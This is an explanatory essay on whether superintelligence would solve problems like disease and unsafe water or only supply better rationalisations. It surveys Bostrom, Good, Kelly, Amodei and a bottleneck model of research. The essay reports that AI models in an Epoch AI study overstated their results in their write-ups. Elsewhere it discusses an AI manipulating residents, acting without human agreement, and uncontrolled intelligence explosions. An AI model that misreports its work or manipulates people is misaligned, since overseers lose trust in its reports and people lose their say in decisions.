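# Would superintelligence solve humanity's problems, or only supply better reasons for what we already do?

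## What exactly do the two sides claim?

A superintelligence is an intellect that far outperforms the best human minds in practically every field. Philosophers, economists and AI researchers disagree about what such an intellect would do about problems like disease, poverty, war and environmental damage. Some expect it to make most of these problems easy to solve. Others say the problems persist for reasons other than a lack of intelligence. Some of those sceptics also claim that people use their intellect mostly to find reasons for what they already believe and want, so more intellect would bring little more than better reasons.

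The philosopher Nick Bostrom, in *Ethical Issues in Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2003), found it hard to think of any problem that a superintelligence could not at least help to solve. On the hopeful view, if the government of a city without clean water asked a superintelligence to fix the supply, the machine would map the leaks, design a cheaper network than any human engineer has managed, invent a better filter if filtration is the costly part, and work out how to pay for it all. UNICEF's *1 in 4 people globally still lack access to safe drinking water* (2025) puts the number of people without safely managed drinking water at 2.1 billion, despite gains since 2015.

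One kind of sceptic would predict that a superintelligence could write a superb plan for cleaning a city's water and the water would still be dirty. In *Superintelligence Isn't Enough* (2025), the political scientist Francis Fukuyama responds to an engineer at a leading AI firm who had forecast clean water for struggling cities. He argues that a machine may understand the obstacles and still have no way of overcoming them. Another kind of sceptic would expect people to use the machine to justify what they already wanted to do. A mayor who never wanted to spend the money could ask it for the case against spending, and would get a better one than any adviser could have written.

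These are separate objections. Fukuyama's is about the city, and it would hold even if everyone there reasoned with perfect honesty. The objection about the mayor is about how people use reasoning, so free pipes wouldn't answer it.

### Superintelligence, intelligence and their neighbours

Bostrom defines superintelligence as an intellect vastly superior to the ablest people in nearly all fields, including social skills, scientific creativity and "general wisdom". He excludes the chess computer Deep Blue because it was clever in only one narrow domain. He also excludes companies and the scientific community. They can do things that no single person could, but they are not unified enough to count as one intellect, and in many fields they do worse than a single person; nobody can have a real-time conversation with the scientific community, for example.

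Two items on his list, wisdom and social skills, need care. If a superintelligence is by definition wiser than anyone, it presumably does not fool itself with convenient reasons, and half the dispute is already settled. If it also has better social skills than anyone by definition, a stubborn city council looks like less of an obstacle. A definition should not settle either question, so it is safer to start with a narrower idea of intelligence and ask separately whether wisdom and influence come with it.

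Bostrom (2012), in *The Superintelligent Will*, describes intelligence as "skill at prediction, planning, and means-ends reasoning in general", or the ability to predict the world and find actions that achieve a given aim. The philosophers Kendra Chilson and Eric Schwitzgebel (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence*, define it slightly differently, as the capacity to achieve goals in environments through the use of information. Their definition requires success, which depends on the surroundings as well as the mind. As they point out, a language model on a server in the desert, with no power source, will not do well. Bostrom's definition requires only finding the right action, so it leaves open whether a good plan for the city ends in clean water, which is the point in dispute.

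*Critique of Superintelligence Part 1*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, lists three meanings of "intelligence" in Bostrom's 2014 book on superintelligence: the ability to do most or all of the cognitive tasks that humans can do, a large amount of some single measurable quantity, and skill at prediction and planning. A machine could meet the first description even if no such quantity exists. Chilson and Schwitzgebel deny that one does. They argue that goals and environments are so varied that any ranking of minds by intelligence depends on an arbitrary choice of weights.

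Intelligence also differs from rationality, at least in the fuller sense that some philosophers give the word. Bostrom borrows an example from the moral philosopher Derek Parfit, who imagined a man with "Future-Tuesday-Indifference". The man cares about his future pains and pleasures as anyone does, except those that will fall on a Tuesday. He would choose agony next Tuesday over a mild headache on Wednesday. Parfit thought this preference irrational. Bostrom takes no position on that, but observes that the man might still be extremely good at getting what he prefers, and so highly intelligent. Psychologists often use "rational" more modestly, for someone whose beliefs follow the evidence. Intelligence does not guarantee such beliefs by definition either, and whether it tends to produce them is a question for experiment.

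Wisdom has no agreed definition, but most people take it to mean some grasp of what is worth wanting and a sense of when to distrust oneself. Bostrom expects a superintelligence to answer ethical questions better than humans do, but only to the extent that those questions have correct answers that can be found through reasoning and evidence.

Power is the ability to bring an outcome about. Bostrom thinks the first superintelligence would probably have a great deal of power because of how well it would plan and the technologies it could develop. This is a reasoned prediction, not part of the definition of superintelligence. Fukuyama refuses to make the same inference from intelligence to power in the case of the city.

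### What "trivial" could mean

Someone who expects superintelligence to make a problem trivial may have any of three things in mind.

- **Findable:** a solution exists, and the superintelligence could find it.
- **Fast:** the superintelligence would find it quickly.
- **Done:** somebody would carry it out.

There is little doubt that the city's problem has a findable solution, since engineers already know what a good municipal water system looks like. Other problems may have no solution to find. If two states each insist on having all of the same valley, no plan gives both what they want, and a very intelligent mediator can only discover this sooner.

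Speed is a separate problem, because even a superintelligence may have to wait for experimental results. If the only known way to learn whether a drug prevents dementia is to give it to healthy 60-year-olds and see who develops the disease, the answer will take years unless the superintelligence finds a faster method. How often it could do that depends on laboratories and materials as much as on intelligence.

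Success in one sense is weak evidence of success in another. If a machine designed the city's network in an afternoon, we would learn that the design could be found quickly, but almost nothing about whether the residents would agree to pay for it. Conversely, a vaccine may take decades to find and then reach most of the world's children within a few years.

However, finding a solution and carrying it out are harder to separate than this suggests. A plan can cover the council as well as the pipes, by setting out whom to persuade, whom to compensate and in what order. In his contribution to Edge's *What Will Change Everything?* (2009), a collection of short predictions, Bostrom expected a superintelligence to be extremely effective at strategy and at "persuading and manipulating". On this view, it would work out the politics along with the engineering. But there may be no workable plan if some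 people would lose under every version of the scheme and have the means to block it. And if the plan works by manipulating the residents, they get clean water in a way that many of them would have refused had they understood it, and more intelligence would not settle whether that counts as solving their problem.

### Rationalisation

The psychoanalyst Ernest Jones introduced the word "rationalisation" to psychology in a short paper he read at the first psychoanalytic congress, in Salzburg in April 1908. He reprinted it as the opening chapter of *Papers on Psycho-Analysis* (1913). In *To Ernest Jones on the occasion of his fiftieth birthday* (1929), Sigmund Freud credited the paper with giving psychoanalysis an indispensable term.

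Jones believed that everyone needs to give a connected and logical account of themselves, and that nobody likes to admit to an irrational act. So when people cannot see the source of an act or belief, or would rather not see it, he argued, they supply "a false explanation that has a plausible ring of rationality". He first proposed calling explanations meant mainly for oneself "evasions" and those meant mainly for other people "rationalisations". He then admitted that no sharp line divided them and suggested using "rationalisations" for both.

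His example of the private kind is a man who grows up among Baptists. The man finds it distasteful to hold a belief merely because his friends do, so he examines the evidence in a way that feels impartial to him and becomes a convinced Baptist. He is offended if anyone suggests that he believes because his father did. Someone from a Catholic home finds the same arguments obviously fallacious.

The example of the public kind comes from medicine. For centuries doctors gave valerian for hysteria because they believed the womb wandered about the body and a foul smell would drive it back down. They kept prescribing the drug after they had dropped the theory. Teachers of neurology, who had to give their students some reason for it, called valerian an "antispasmodic", a word Jones doubted meant anything. Chemists had by then identified an "active principle", which doctors gave as a zinc salt coated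 in sugar to hide the taste. Some authorities even marvelled that the ancients had found such a valuable treatment with such an absurd explanation. The profession had learned a good deal, and it used that knowledge to give better reasons for the same prescription.

Rationalisation means explaining a belief or an act with reasons that did not produce it. It differs from lying, because the Baptist believes his own account. A rationalised belief can also be true. Valerian might have helped patients, though the talk of antispasmodics proved nothing either way. The Baptist also engaged in what psychologists call motivated reasoning when he steered his weighing of the evidence towards the conclusion he wanted. He rationalised afterwards, when he told people that the evidence had convinced him.

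Jones's paper is weak evidence. He gives illustrations but no counts, and he is very sure that he can tell what really caused another person's belief. The comparison with the Catholic is the best part of the paper, because in it people with different upbringings reach different verdicts on the same arguments.

The strong version of this claim is that people use intellect only to justify what they want to believe or do, and never reason their way out of it. A single honest change of mind refutes that, and even Jones did not go so far. He thought people deceived themselves most when they had left experience and scientific verification behind, which implies that those two limit self-deception. The weak version is that people use intellect more to justify their views than to correct them. This is a claim about proportions, so no single case can establish or refute it, and the proportion may well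 differ between physics and family quarrels. The cognitive scientists Hugo Mercier and Dan Sperber, who think reasoning evolved for arguing with other people, have done the most to make something like the weak version respectable.

Even if the weak claim is true, it leaves the main question open, because it describes only how often people now justify themselves rather than correct themselves. For superintelligence, the question is how that ratio changes as intelligence grows. Even if people justify themselves nine times for every time they correct themselves, a more intelligent mind might do better on both counts, or much worse.

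### An early quarrel about smarter people

Members of the internet forum LessWrong argued about that shift in human beings in June 2009. They were responding to *Intelligence enhancement as existential risk mitigation* (Roko, 2009), a post in which a forum user proposed making people more intelligent to lower the risk of a catastrophe that ends or permanently cripples civilisation.

One commenter expected greater intelligence to do little good, even among scientists. Wise people would get better at following complex theories, but foolish people would find cleverer ways to delude themselves. Since the commenter believed that fools outnumber the wise, the world would gain nothing overall and might lose. An opponent applied what philosophers call the reversal test, asking whether lowering intelligence would do good if raising it would do harm. Anyone who thinks neither change would help must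 believe that people already have exactly the right amount of intelligence, which would be a remarkable coincidence. The sceptic first denied that lowering it would help, but later allowed that science as a whole might advance faster if every scientist were a little less intelligent, since the bad ones would lose some of their skill at specious argument. That reply is consistent, but few people would be confident that it is true.

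The opponent also argued from evolution that an artificial boost to intelligence would make people deceive themselves less. Natural selection fitted our habits of self-deception to the brains we have now, and a boost would upset that fit, much as soot upsets the lungs. Somebody objected that the change might just as easily make people better at deceiving themselves. The opponent conceded this and revised the claim to say that more intelligence would probably affect self-deception, for better or worse, and that one would have to look at the evidence to find out which.

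The opponent suggested that in a large group where each person clings to a falsehood picked at random, making everyone more intelligent would still bring the group closer to the truth. The reply was that cherished falsehoods are not random. People who live together tend to share them, and then no one nearby has a motive to object. Another participant suspected that verbal intelligence originally evolved for deceiving others. The reply was that the ability to detect lies must then have evolved alongside it, but that people seem to use it mostly on those they already distrust, and seldom on themselves.

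### Room between the two positions

A superintelligence could solve some problems and merely improve our excuses on others. Chilson and Schwitzgebel expect AI systems to combine superhuman ability at some tasks with surprising failures at others, and they think this much more likely than a machine that beats people at virtually everything. Problems also differ in how much room they leave for rationalisation. Hardly anyone cares which molecule turns out to kill a parasite, so there is little to rationalise in the search for one, and a better reasoner would face few obstacles until the trials begin. In the city without water, the man who sells it from a truck at a high price may oppose the pipes without deceiving himself about why. But almost everyone who asks what a rich country owes to people abroad has a stake in the answer. On that question, a cleverer adviser could do a great deal of good,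 or could make a comfortable answer much harder to argue with.

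## Why expect greater intelligence to solve our other problems?

The case for expecting a great deal from a superintelligence rests on four premises.

1. Solving a problem means finding a good plan and carrying it out.
2. Intelligence is what finds plans.
3. A superintelligence would find far better plans than people do.
4. People would carry those plans out, or the machine would.

If all four premises hold, a superintelligence would solve most of our problems. The argument has one small gap, because a plan can be far better than anything people have thought of and still fall short. For example, no plan could get a crew to the nearest star within a week. Otherwise the reasoning works, and the first two premises are hard to dispute, since one is close to a definition and the other follows from Bostrom's definition of intelligence. People who reject the conclusion usually doubt that the plans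 would be so much better, or that anyone would carry them out.

### The last invention

The statistician I. J. Good made the best-known early version of the argument. Good (1966) imagined an "ultraintelligent machine" that could far surpass anyone at every intellectual activity. Because designing machines is an intellectual activity, this machine could design a better one, which could design a better one still. Good called the result an "intelligence explosion". The first ultraintelligent machine would then be the last invention people ever needed to make, provided it was "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control".

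Good thought that human survival depended on building such a machine early. He also thought it more likely than not that someone would build one in the twentieth century, a prediction Vernor Vinge later quoted in *Technological Singularity* (1993). He was wrong about the date, but that is weak evidence against his argument. He promised less about politics, writing that the machines could even make "useful political and economic suggestions" (quoted on a Roanoke College web page), which governments can ignore.

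A machine slightly cleverer than the best engineers would presumably do only slightly better engineering, so the argument relies on an intelligence explosion to make the engineering far better. In November 1996 the economist Robin Hanson questioned this step in an exchange with Eliezer Yudkowsky, then a teenager and later one of the best-known writers on AI risk. Yudkowsky (1996) had written that a smarter being is better able to invent still smarter ones, so "everything goes to infinity". Hanson replied that this depends on how quickly getting smarter becomes harder. If the difficulty grows faster than the ability, each generation takes longer than the last and the explosion peters out.

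The same contest takes place in every field of research. In *From AGI to ASI*, Genewein, Franklin and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2026) describe it as a race between how much AI contributes and how much more effort each new advance takes. They think the difference between the two is very hard to measure reliably early on.

### Hard for whom?

Two days after the exchange with Hanson, Yudkowsky announced an essay called *Staring into the Singularity*. Its central idea was that a problem is hard only relative to the ability of the mind trying to solve it. Most people cannot multiply two three-digit numbers in their heads, but a pocket calculator does it at once. In *Re: Singularity-worship* (1996), a post from that December, Yudkowsky quoted the essay's definition of smartness as "the measure of what you see as obvious", what you find obvious in hindsight, what you can understand and what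 you can invent. He then imagined a step up in smartness that would make everything people can now invent obvious and all human knowledge visible at a glance, like a picture. He said he had thought of this step in about thirty seconds, and he has since called everything he wrote in 2002 or earlier completely obsolete.

People still hold the essay's idea that difficulty is relative, and for many problems it is plainly right. But Yudkowsky also compared the gap between inventing an answer and understanding one to the gap between P and NP in computer science, which suggests a limit. P is the class of problems that a computer can solve quickly, and NP is the class whose answers it can check quickly. Most computer scientists believe that some problems in NP have no quick method of solution. If they are right, those problems would be hard for any solver. Genewein and colleagues likewise expect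 physics and the theory of computation to limit any superintelligence. This may matter little in practice. There may be no method that quickly finds the best route for every possible set of addresses, but a delivery company can use a route that is slightly longer.

The Singularity Institute, which Yudkowsky helped to found in 2000, took up the argument. In an introduction that Nicolas Nova (2004) quoted on his blog, the institute predicted that people would create smarter-than-human minds within years or decades, and said that our model of the future breaks down once it contains them. That claim is hard to reconcile with any promise that those minds will cure diseases. A partial answer is that a chess novice can predict that a grandmaster will win without predicting a single move. But the novice can do this only by knowing that the grandmaster wants to win and that the game can be won.

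Some enthusiasts concluded that anyone who cares about poverty should work on superintelligence instead. *The Brin/Kelly challenge*, a mailing-list post from April 2000, described efforts against hunger and poverty as saturated, so that even huge efforts would achieve only small or medium-sized results. *Writing feedback requested*, by a LessWrong user, urged the philosopher Thomas Pogge, who works on institutions to end poverty, to pursue a "positive Singularity". The computer scientist Scott Aaronson disagreed in *The Singularity Is Far*. He accepted that superintelligent AI might exist in a century, but argued that people still need to work on war, poverty and disease. His position is stronger. Ordinary effort still achieves a good deal, as the gains in access to safe water since 2015 show, and the enthusiasts must also assume that superintelligence will come soon and that a poverty campaigner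 could do something useful about it.

### Chimpanzees, copies and speed

Supporters of the argument often point to our own species. In *The Power of Intelligence*, published by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, Yudkowsky writes that anyone judging the animals five million years ago would have bet on those with claws, shells or venom. Our ancestors had soft fingers that could not break a tree, but their descendants cured smallpox, built aeroplanes and walked on the Moon. He credits all of this to a single faculty, intelligence. He also objects to equating intelligence with book learning, because charisma comes from the brain too and people had to think of guns and money before they could exist.

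A human brain is only about four times the size of a chimpanzee's, yet chimpanzees are far from being able to build spacecraft. If such a modest increase made that much difference, another might do the same.

One objection is that people reached the Moon by talking, writing and building on centuries of other people's work, rather than through any one person's intelligence. A person who grew up alone in a forest might not manage to make a decent spear. When our ancestors learned to pass on knowledge, they may have crossed a threshold that can be crossed only once. But a chimpanzee with access to a library would still not learn algebra, so individual ability must matter as well. The printing press also brought large gains long after people could speak and write, which suggests that better communication can bring such gains more than once.

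Human evolution also suggests that the benefits of thinking did not fall sharply as intelligence increased. The brain uses about a fifth of the body's energy, so if extra thinking had stopped helping our ancestors, natural selection should have favoured smaller brains that needed less food as brains became more efficient. Instead the brain grew. This evidence covers only intelligence up to the human level, and only its benefits for surviving and having children. People used their intelligence both to eradicate smallpox and to build nuclear weapons, and nothing in the comparison with chimpanzees suggests that greater intelligence would favour beneficial uses.

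Software has advantages over people even without a great leap in the quality of thought. Genewein and colleagues note that a language model can take in several books within seconds, that more hardware can make it think faster, and that its owners can copy it along with everything it has learned. Bostrom put the cost of an extra copy at close to zero, excluding hardware. Genewein and colleagues count a system as superintelligent only if it outperforms tens of thousands of well-coordinated experts working on one problem for ten years, and does so in perhaps a tenth of the time.

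They also conservatively estimate that the cost of a fixed piece of AI work falls to a quarter each year. At that rate, a job that costs $1 billion today would cost about $250,000 in six years and just under $1,000 in ten. A town's water office could then afford an amount of thinking that only a government or a very large company can buy today. But ten years is a long time to extend any trend. A million copies of one mind may also all miss the same thing, and none of them can speed up an experiment that takes a year.

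### What the optimists promise

Bostrom goes furthest in his 2003 paper, where he says that a superintelligence could eliminate disease, poverty, environmental destruction and "unnecessary suffering of all kinds". People seldom repeat his condition that the machine would have advanced nanotechnology, the ability to build things molecule by molecule. He expected a superintelligence to develop this quickly, along with an end to ageing. His claim about poverty is therefore partly a claim about manufacturing. If machines could make almost anything for almost nothing, the poor could have plenty without the rich giving anything up. In his later book *Deep Utopia*, Bostrom supposes that technology has produced a "solved world" and asks what would give people's lives a point in it.

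The heads of AI companies now make similar claims. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, wrote *Machines of Loving Grace* (2024) about what powerful AI might do for physical and mental health, poverty, peace and governance, and work and meaning. He called his predictions radical and warned that all of them could easily be wrong. Demis Hassabis, a co-founder of Google DeepMind, said on American television in April 2025 that AI might help end all disease, perhaps within a decade or so. Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, wrote in June 2025 that people could in theory have anything else if they had abundant intelligence, abundant energy and good governance.

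These men run or helped found companies that sell AI, so their hopes are weak evidence. Altman also concedes a lot by mentioning good governance, because many of the people without clean water live under bad governments. Genewein and colleagues are more guarded than Hassabis. They say that even AI far beyond human level might not cure ageing or restore the climate.

### What AI solved in 2026, and what it didn't

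By late 2026, there was better evidence than promises for judging whether AI finds better plans than people. *The Power of Intelligence* had listed achievements that sound absurd when promised all at once, including a trip to Mars, cures for cancer and ageing, and a proof of the Riemann hypothesis. The Riemann hypothesis has since been proved.

In 1859 Bernhard Riemann conjectured that the important zeros of a certain function all lie on one line, which would tightly constrain how the prime numbers are spread. On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof he had developed with the company's model, Claude. According to Techno-Science's *An AI solves the Riemann hypothesis* (2026), the work took about six weeks. The proof was 17 million lines of Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step. By the next day specialists had confirmed with several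 independent programs that the proof was valid and that the statement it proved was the Riemann hypothesis.

Claude worked on the proof with Levent Alpöge. In an account quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz's *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*, Alpöge says he chose the approach, which combined two ideas that had worked in a toy version of the problem, and that Claude far outpaced him near the end. Yudkowsky remarked that a week earlier forecasters had expected a proof in 2035.

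It was one of many successes. Hindustan Times' *AI has conquered mathematics’ greatest challenge* (2026) reports that mathematicians had solved hundreds of long-standing problems with AI since September. One was a weaker version of the Riemann hypothesis, which an OpenAI model proved in October. The Oxford mathematician Jonathan Keating found that the proof used many familiar ideas that people had toyed with but had perhaps lacked the courage, foresight or mental capacity to combine.

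Four days after Alpöge's announcement, OpenAI released a strongly polynomial algorithm for linear programming, solving a problem that the researcher Sophie Huiberts counts among the two biggest in optimisation. Linear programming means finding the best mix of quantities within fixed limits, such as the cheapest way to supply a hundred shops from five warehouses. In a strongly polynomial algorithm, the number of arithmetic steps grows moderately with the number of quantities and limits, and does not depend on how many digits the figures have. Companies already solve linear programming problems quickly with older methods, so the advance is mainly theoretical for now.

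AI has done much worse at open-ended research. In *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (October 2026), the research group Epoch AI asked models to invent an AI training method as good as a recent human one that the models had not seen. The models could spend thousands of dollars on experiments. GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15% of the human method's gain and Claude Fable 5 achieved 2%, and their write-ups overstated the results. Two newer models came closer to matching the human method, but they already knew about it. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (July 2026), Kirgis and colleagues gave agents two research questions whose answers nobody had yet published. The agents did all the engineering, but the researchers who had originally worked on the questions rejected both results.

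One task and two questions are a small sample, and the systems also differed. International Business Times' *Claude-Assisted Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) reports that Alpöge used an internal version of Claude, so part of the gap may be due to a difference between model generations.

Still, the two kinds of task differ in ways that probably matter. The Riemann hypothesis has an exact statement, and a computer can easily check any proposed proof. A model can therefore make many attempts and learn which ones fail, and it can't get a flawed proof accepted through persuasive wording. Yudkowsky expects the methods behind the proof to make AI very good at "anything you can definitely test". Epoch AI's task could also be tested, by measuring how much a training method helps, but each measurement required an expensive experiment. The agents in the study by Kirgis and colleagues had to satisfy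 experts who judged whether the work answered the question at all.

Most practical problems have no checker that can confirm a solution is right. Heylighen (2026), in *The Evolutionary Origin of Values*, points out that even someone buying a household product weighs its price, safety, reliability, looks and much else. There is no formula for trading safety against elegance. Planning a city's water supply is harder, because someone must decide which district gets pipes first and what the poorest households pay. Heylighen concludes that nobody can write down a complete measure of success for decisions like these. Machines may still be able to make good decisions, since people do so without a formula. He accepts that AI may come to make better decisions than people do by absorbing human values from human writing.

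We don't know whether the gap will last. Understanding AI's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem* raises the possibility that models could solve the hardest problems in mathematics and still struggle to plan a wedding. It also quotes the mathematician Terence Tao, who said in March 2026 that a proof of the Riemann hypothesis would need a new type of mathematics or a new connection between distant fields. If Tao was right, AI has already helped to produce something original, and in other areas it may lack feedback more than imagination. In that case, the gap should narrow wherever someone can build a cheap and accurate test, such as a good simulation of a water network. It should last longest where the only test is to try the plan on real people, or where those people disagree about what counts as success.

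### Who would carry the plans out?

The most disputed of the four premises is that people or machines would carry out the plans. Success in mathematics hardly bears on it, because a proof needs nobody's cooperation. The Fields medallist James Maynard said no human yet fully understands the Riemann proof, International Business Times reports. Mathematicians can still accept it because they trust the checkers. A council that received a water plan nobody could understand would have no such checker, and would have to decide whether to trust the machine.

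People may also understand a plan and still not want it. *The hard problems for superintelligence*, an essay on Substack, lists religious and cultural conflicts, which arguments seldom settle, and problems whose solution requires some people to give up privileges. It also points out that ending starvation and poverty requires no new technology. Even people who want a change can be slow to adopt it. In 1998, Hal Finney wrote to Hanson that he expected laboratories to produce ideas far faster than society could absorb them, while some people rushed ahead and others hung back.

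Optimists have two replies. The first is Bostrom's idea of abundance. If pipes cost almost nothing, fewer people have a reason to block them. That should help a good deal in disputes over money, but much less when two groups want the same holy site. The second is to let the machine act for itself. If it had the power Bostrom expects, it would need nobody's agreement, but the outcome would then depend on its goals. Bostrom wanted its highest goal to be friendliness towards humanity as a whole, and warned that its makers might build it to serve only themselves. Muehlhauser and Salamon (2012) thought a controlled intelligence explosion would benefit humanity enormously and an uncontrolled one could destroy everything we value.

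A machine might also leave the decisions to people and persuade them. The Substack essay allows that superhuman persuasion could make even its hard problems solvable, in ways that "could be deeply unsafe". A machine that could persuade any council to lay pipes could presumably persuade it just as easily not to, depending on who gave the instructions.

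## How much does intelligence add when experiments, materials and time are scarce?

A city council that wants clean water and trusts a superintelligence to help still needs a plan that works, and thinking alone may not produce one. Suppose the city's wells carry a parasite that no existing drug kills. However intelligent the machine is, somebody will probably have to grow the parasite, test compounds on it and give the best one to patients, and each step takes time. So whether a superintelligence would find far better plans than people do depends partly on how much of discovery is thinking.

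### Kelly and Anissimov on "thinkism"

Kevin Kelly, the founding executive editor of *Wired*, thought enthusiasts for superintelligence had forgotten the need for experiments. In *Thinkism*, a 2008 essay on his blog The Technium, he gave that name to the idea that one can solve a problem just by thinking about it cleverly enough. He quoted a scenario in which a new superintelligence takes over the internet's spare computing power within hours and solves protein folding for artificial proteins a few hours later. It then orders proteins from laboratories by email, and two days later the proteins arrive by courier and assemble themselves into a tiny machine that can build more advanced machines. Kelly expected that "not much" would really happen the day after such a mind appeared.

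He argued that nobody could work out how cells age by reading all the published biology, because biologists have not yet collected the data needed. Collecting it takes days, months or years because experiments have to wait for the cells' metabolism. Physicists a thousand times smarter than today's would learn nothing new about subatomic particles without a collider. Simulations would help, but someone would have to check them against real cells, and those experiments would be just as slow.

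Kelly expected a superintelligence to speed up science, and he hoped it would do so significantly. He denied only that the results would be immediate.

Michael Anissimov, who wrote about future technology, replied in *Think Twice* (2013). He divided the dispute into two questions: how much data a mind needs to reach a given conclusion, and whether experiments can go faster than they do now.

On the first, he pointed out that people often have everything they need for a discovery long before anyone makes it. The Egyptians, Greeks and Romans could have made a hot-air balloon, but as far as we know nobody flew in one until 1783. He also cited a study in which half the participants recognised Napoleon in a picture only six pixels by seven. The balloon is the better example. People can recognise Napoleon in so few pixels because they have already seen detailed paintings of him, so the experiment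 shows how much earlier data helps. A mind studying a new disease may have no comparable data.

Anissimov listed four ways to get more from experiments: run them faster, use less material, run many at once, and choose better ones. He described a robotic system that carries out 1,536 chemical tests at a time, using 23 billionths of a litre of each compound. He also suggested that a higher intelligence might learn from ten experiments what a lesser one learns from a thousand, though he had no evidence for that ratio.

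Running tests in parallel greatly speeds up a search through thousands of compounds, but it can't shorten a study of what a drug does after a year of use, because participants still have to take it for a year. Anissimov accepted that researchers would still need physical experiments to check their simulations, so he and Kelly differed mainly over how many experiments that would require and how long they would take.

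### Protein folding as a test case

Part of the scenario that Kelly mocked has since come true. A protein is a chain of smaller molecules that folds into a shape, and the shape largely determines what the protein does. Working out one shape in the laboratory could take months or years. In 2020 DeepMind showed that its AlphaFold program could predict many shapes from the chain alone, often about as accurately as an experiment. A prediction usually takes minutes or hours. By 2022 the company had released predictions for about 200 million proteins.

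Anissimov's side can fairly cite AlphaFold as a case of thought replacing experiment. As Amodei notes, it did much better than decades of careful physics modelling. It learned from public laboratory data, so other researchers had the same data but lacked a method for combining it.

Kelly's side can reply that AlphaFold depended on earlier experiments, since it learned from more than 100,000 protein structures that laboratories had measured over about half a century. The scenario also involved artificial proteins that build themselves into a working machine, which is much harder than predicting the shapes of natural ones.

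However, a superintelligence that arrived in 2045 would inherit every archive that people had built by then. The half-century of laboratory work explains why no AI could have predicted protein shapes in 1960, but it doesn't imply that a later AI would be slow. Its speed in any given field would depend on whether the existing data already contained the answer. The protein archive was large and accurate, and it recorded what researchers wanted to predict. Nobody has a comparable archive showing which treatments make people live longer, and building one directly would mean following patients for decades.

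### Amodei's five limits

In *Machines of Loving Grace*, Amodei rejects both the view that powerful AI would transform the world within days and the view that it would add very little. He proposes thinking in terms of the marginal returns to intelligence, meaning how much more of a result one gets from a little more intelligence when everything else stays the same. An air force that has run out of planes gains little from hiring more pilots. For intelligence, he lists five things that might play the part of the planes:

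- The speed of the outside world. Cells, animals and machinery work at their own pace, and many experiments have to wait for the results of earlier ones.
- The need for data. Particle physicists have plenty of theories and too few measurements to choose between them.
- Intrinsic complexity. Some systems are chaotic, so even a very powerful AI could predict them only slightly further ahead than people can now.
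- Constraints from people, including laws, habits and the duty not to harm anyone.
- Physical laws. Nothing travels faster than light, and a computer must spend some minimum energy on every bit it erases.

Economists call a scarce input a bottleneck when it limits the result no matter how abundant the other inputs are. Amodei treats only physical laws as absolute limits. He expects most other bottlenecks to become less restrictive over time, because a sufficiently intelligent mind can find ways around them. For example, it might invent a test in a dish that replaces one in live animals, or design a better particle accelerator.

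He guesses that powerful AI could make the most important discoveries in biology at least ten times as fast, so that the next 50 to 100 years of progress would take 5 to 10. By his estimate, about one major discovery a year drives more than half of all progress in the field. Most of these discoveries are new methods of measuring or altering living things. A small number of people make them, often repeatedly, which suggests that skill matters more than luck or long experiments. Some discoveries also came late. Biologists had known about CRISPR, part of the bacterial immune system, since the 1980s, but took another 25 years to see that they could use it to edit genes.

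CRISPR is good evidence that valuable data can go unused, but we notice it because it proved useful. In the 1980s it was one of many curious facts about bacteria, and a cleverer biologist might still have needed experiments to find out which of them were useful. The point about repeat discoverers is weaker, since early success also brings a scientist money, equipment and good students. *Dario Amodei on AI and the optimistic scenario* (2024), a reply on the economics blog Marginal Revolution, agrees with much of Amodei's essay but expects slower progress, because human failings, institutions and laws seem to be a tighter limit than he allows.

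Amodei does not think AI could deliver 100 years of progress in one year, because some experiments have to follow others and each takes time. But he offers no calculation to show why the speedup would be tenfold rather than threefold or thirtyfold.

### A model of research with bottlenecks

The economist Benjamin Jones (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Research and Development*, turned Amodei's question into a formula. He treats research as a large number of tasks, such as reading, choosing a hypothesis, growing cells, running an instrument and writing up the result. Some tasks are done by machines and the rest by people. If r is the output at each task, the speed of progress is proportional to

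[average of r^θ]^(1/θ)

The number θ (theta) sets how badly a weak task holds back the strong ones. When θ is 1, combined output is the ordinary average, and a huge output at one task makes up for a small output at another. When θ is −1, it is the harmonic mean, in which small values count most. Suppose two equally important tasks both start with an output of 1, and one of them then improves without limit. The ordinary average grows without limit, while the harmonic mean only approaches 2. Jones assumes θ is below zero in research.

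A laboratory in the model has a fixed budget, which it divides between machines and people so as to make the fastest progress. Call the share it spends on machines s. Now let machines become λ (lambda) times as productive at the tasks they already do. Progress speeds up by a factor of

(1 − (1 − λ^−b)s)^(−1/b), where b = θ/(θ − 1)

In the model, the cost of a unit of progress, raised to the power b, is the sum of a machine part and a human part. If the total starts at 1, the machine part is s and the human part is 1 − s. When machines get λ times better, the machine part is multiplied by λ^−b and the human part doesn't change. The new total is the expression in the formula's outer brackets, and raising it to the power −1/b converts it from a cost into a speed.

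In this example, θ = −1, so b = ½, and s = ⅓, roughly the share of American research spending that does not go on wages. If machines become ten times as productive, the machine part falls from 0.333 to 0.105. Adding the human part of 0.667 gives 0.772, so progress speeds up by a factor of 1/0.772², or about 1.68. A hundredfold improvement in machine productivity speeds up progress by a factor of 2.04, and an infinite improvement by only 2.25.

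That last figure is 1.5 times 1.5. Infinitely good machines no longer slow the work, which makes progress 1.5 times as fast. In the model they also cost nothing to run, so the laboratory can spend its whole budget, rather than two thirds, on people, which makes progress 1.5 times as fast again.

Even a factor of 2.25 may be too high, because spending on things other than wages includes telescopes, chemicals and buildings. Benjamin Jones calculates that if AI does only half of the non-human tasks, infinite intelligence speeds up progress by a factor of 1.44.

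These figures assume that people keep doing every task they do now. The ceiling rises sharply if AI takes over some of those tasks. If AI is infinitely good and people keep a fraction ρ (rho) of their present tasks, the ceiling is (ρ(1 − s))^(−1/b). If AI takes over 90% of human tasks, ρ is 0.1 and the ceiling is 225. The table uses his full formula, again with θ = −1 and s = ⅓, and assumes that machines start with half of all tasks.

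| Share of human research tasks that AI takes over | Machines 10 times as productive | 100 times | Infinitely productive |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.7 | 2.0 | 2.25 |
| 25% | 2.5 | 3.4 | 4 |
| 50% | 4.1 | 6.8 | 9 |
| 90% | 14 | 59 | 225 |

Handing more tasks to machines usually does more than making them better at the tasks they already have. With machines ten times as productive, handing over 90% of the human tasks instead of none raises the factor from 1.7 to 14. Making the machines infinitely productive without handing over any human tasks raises it only from 1.7 to 2.25.

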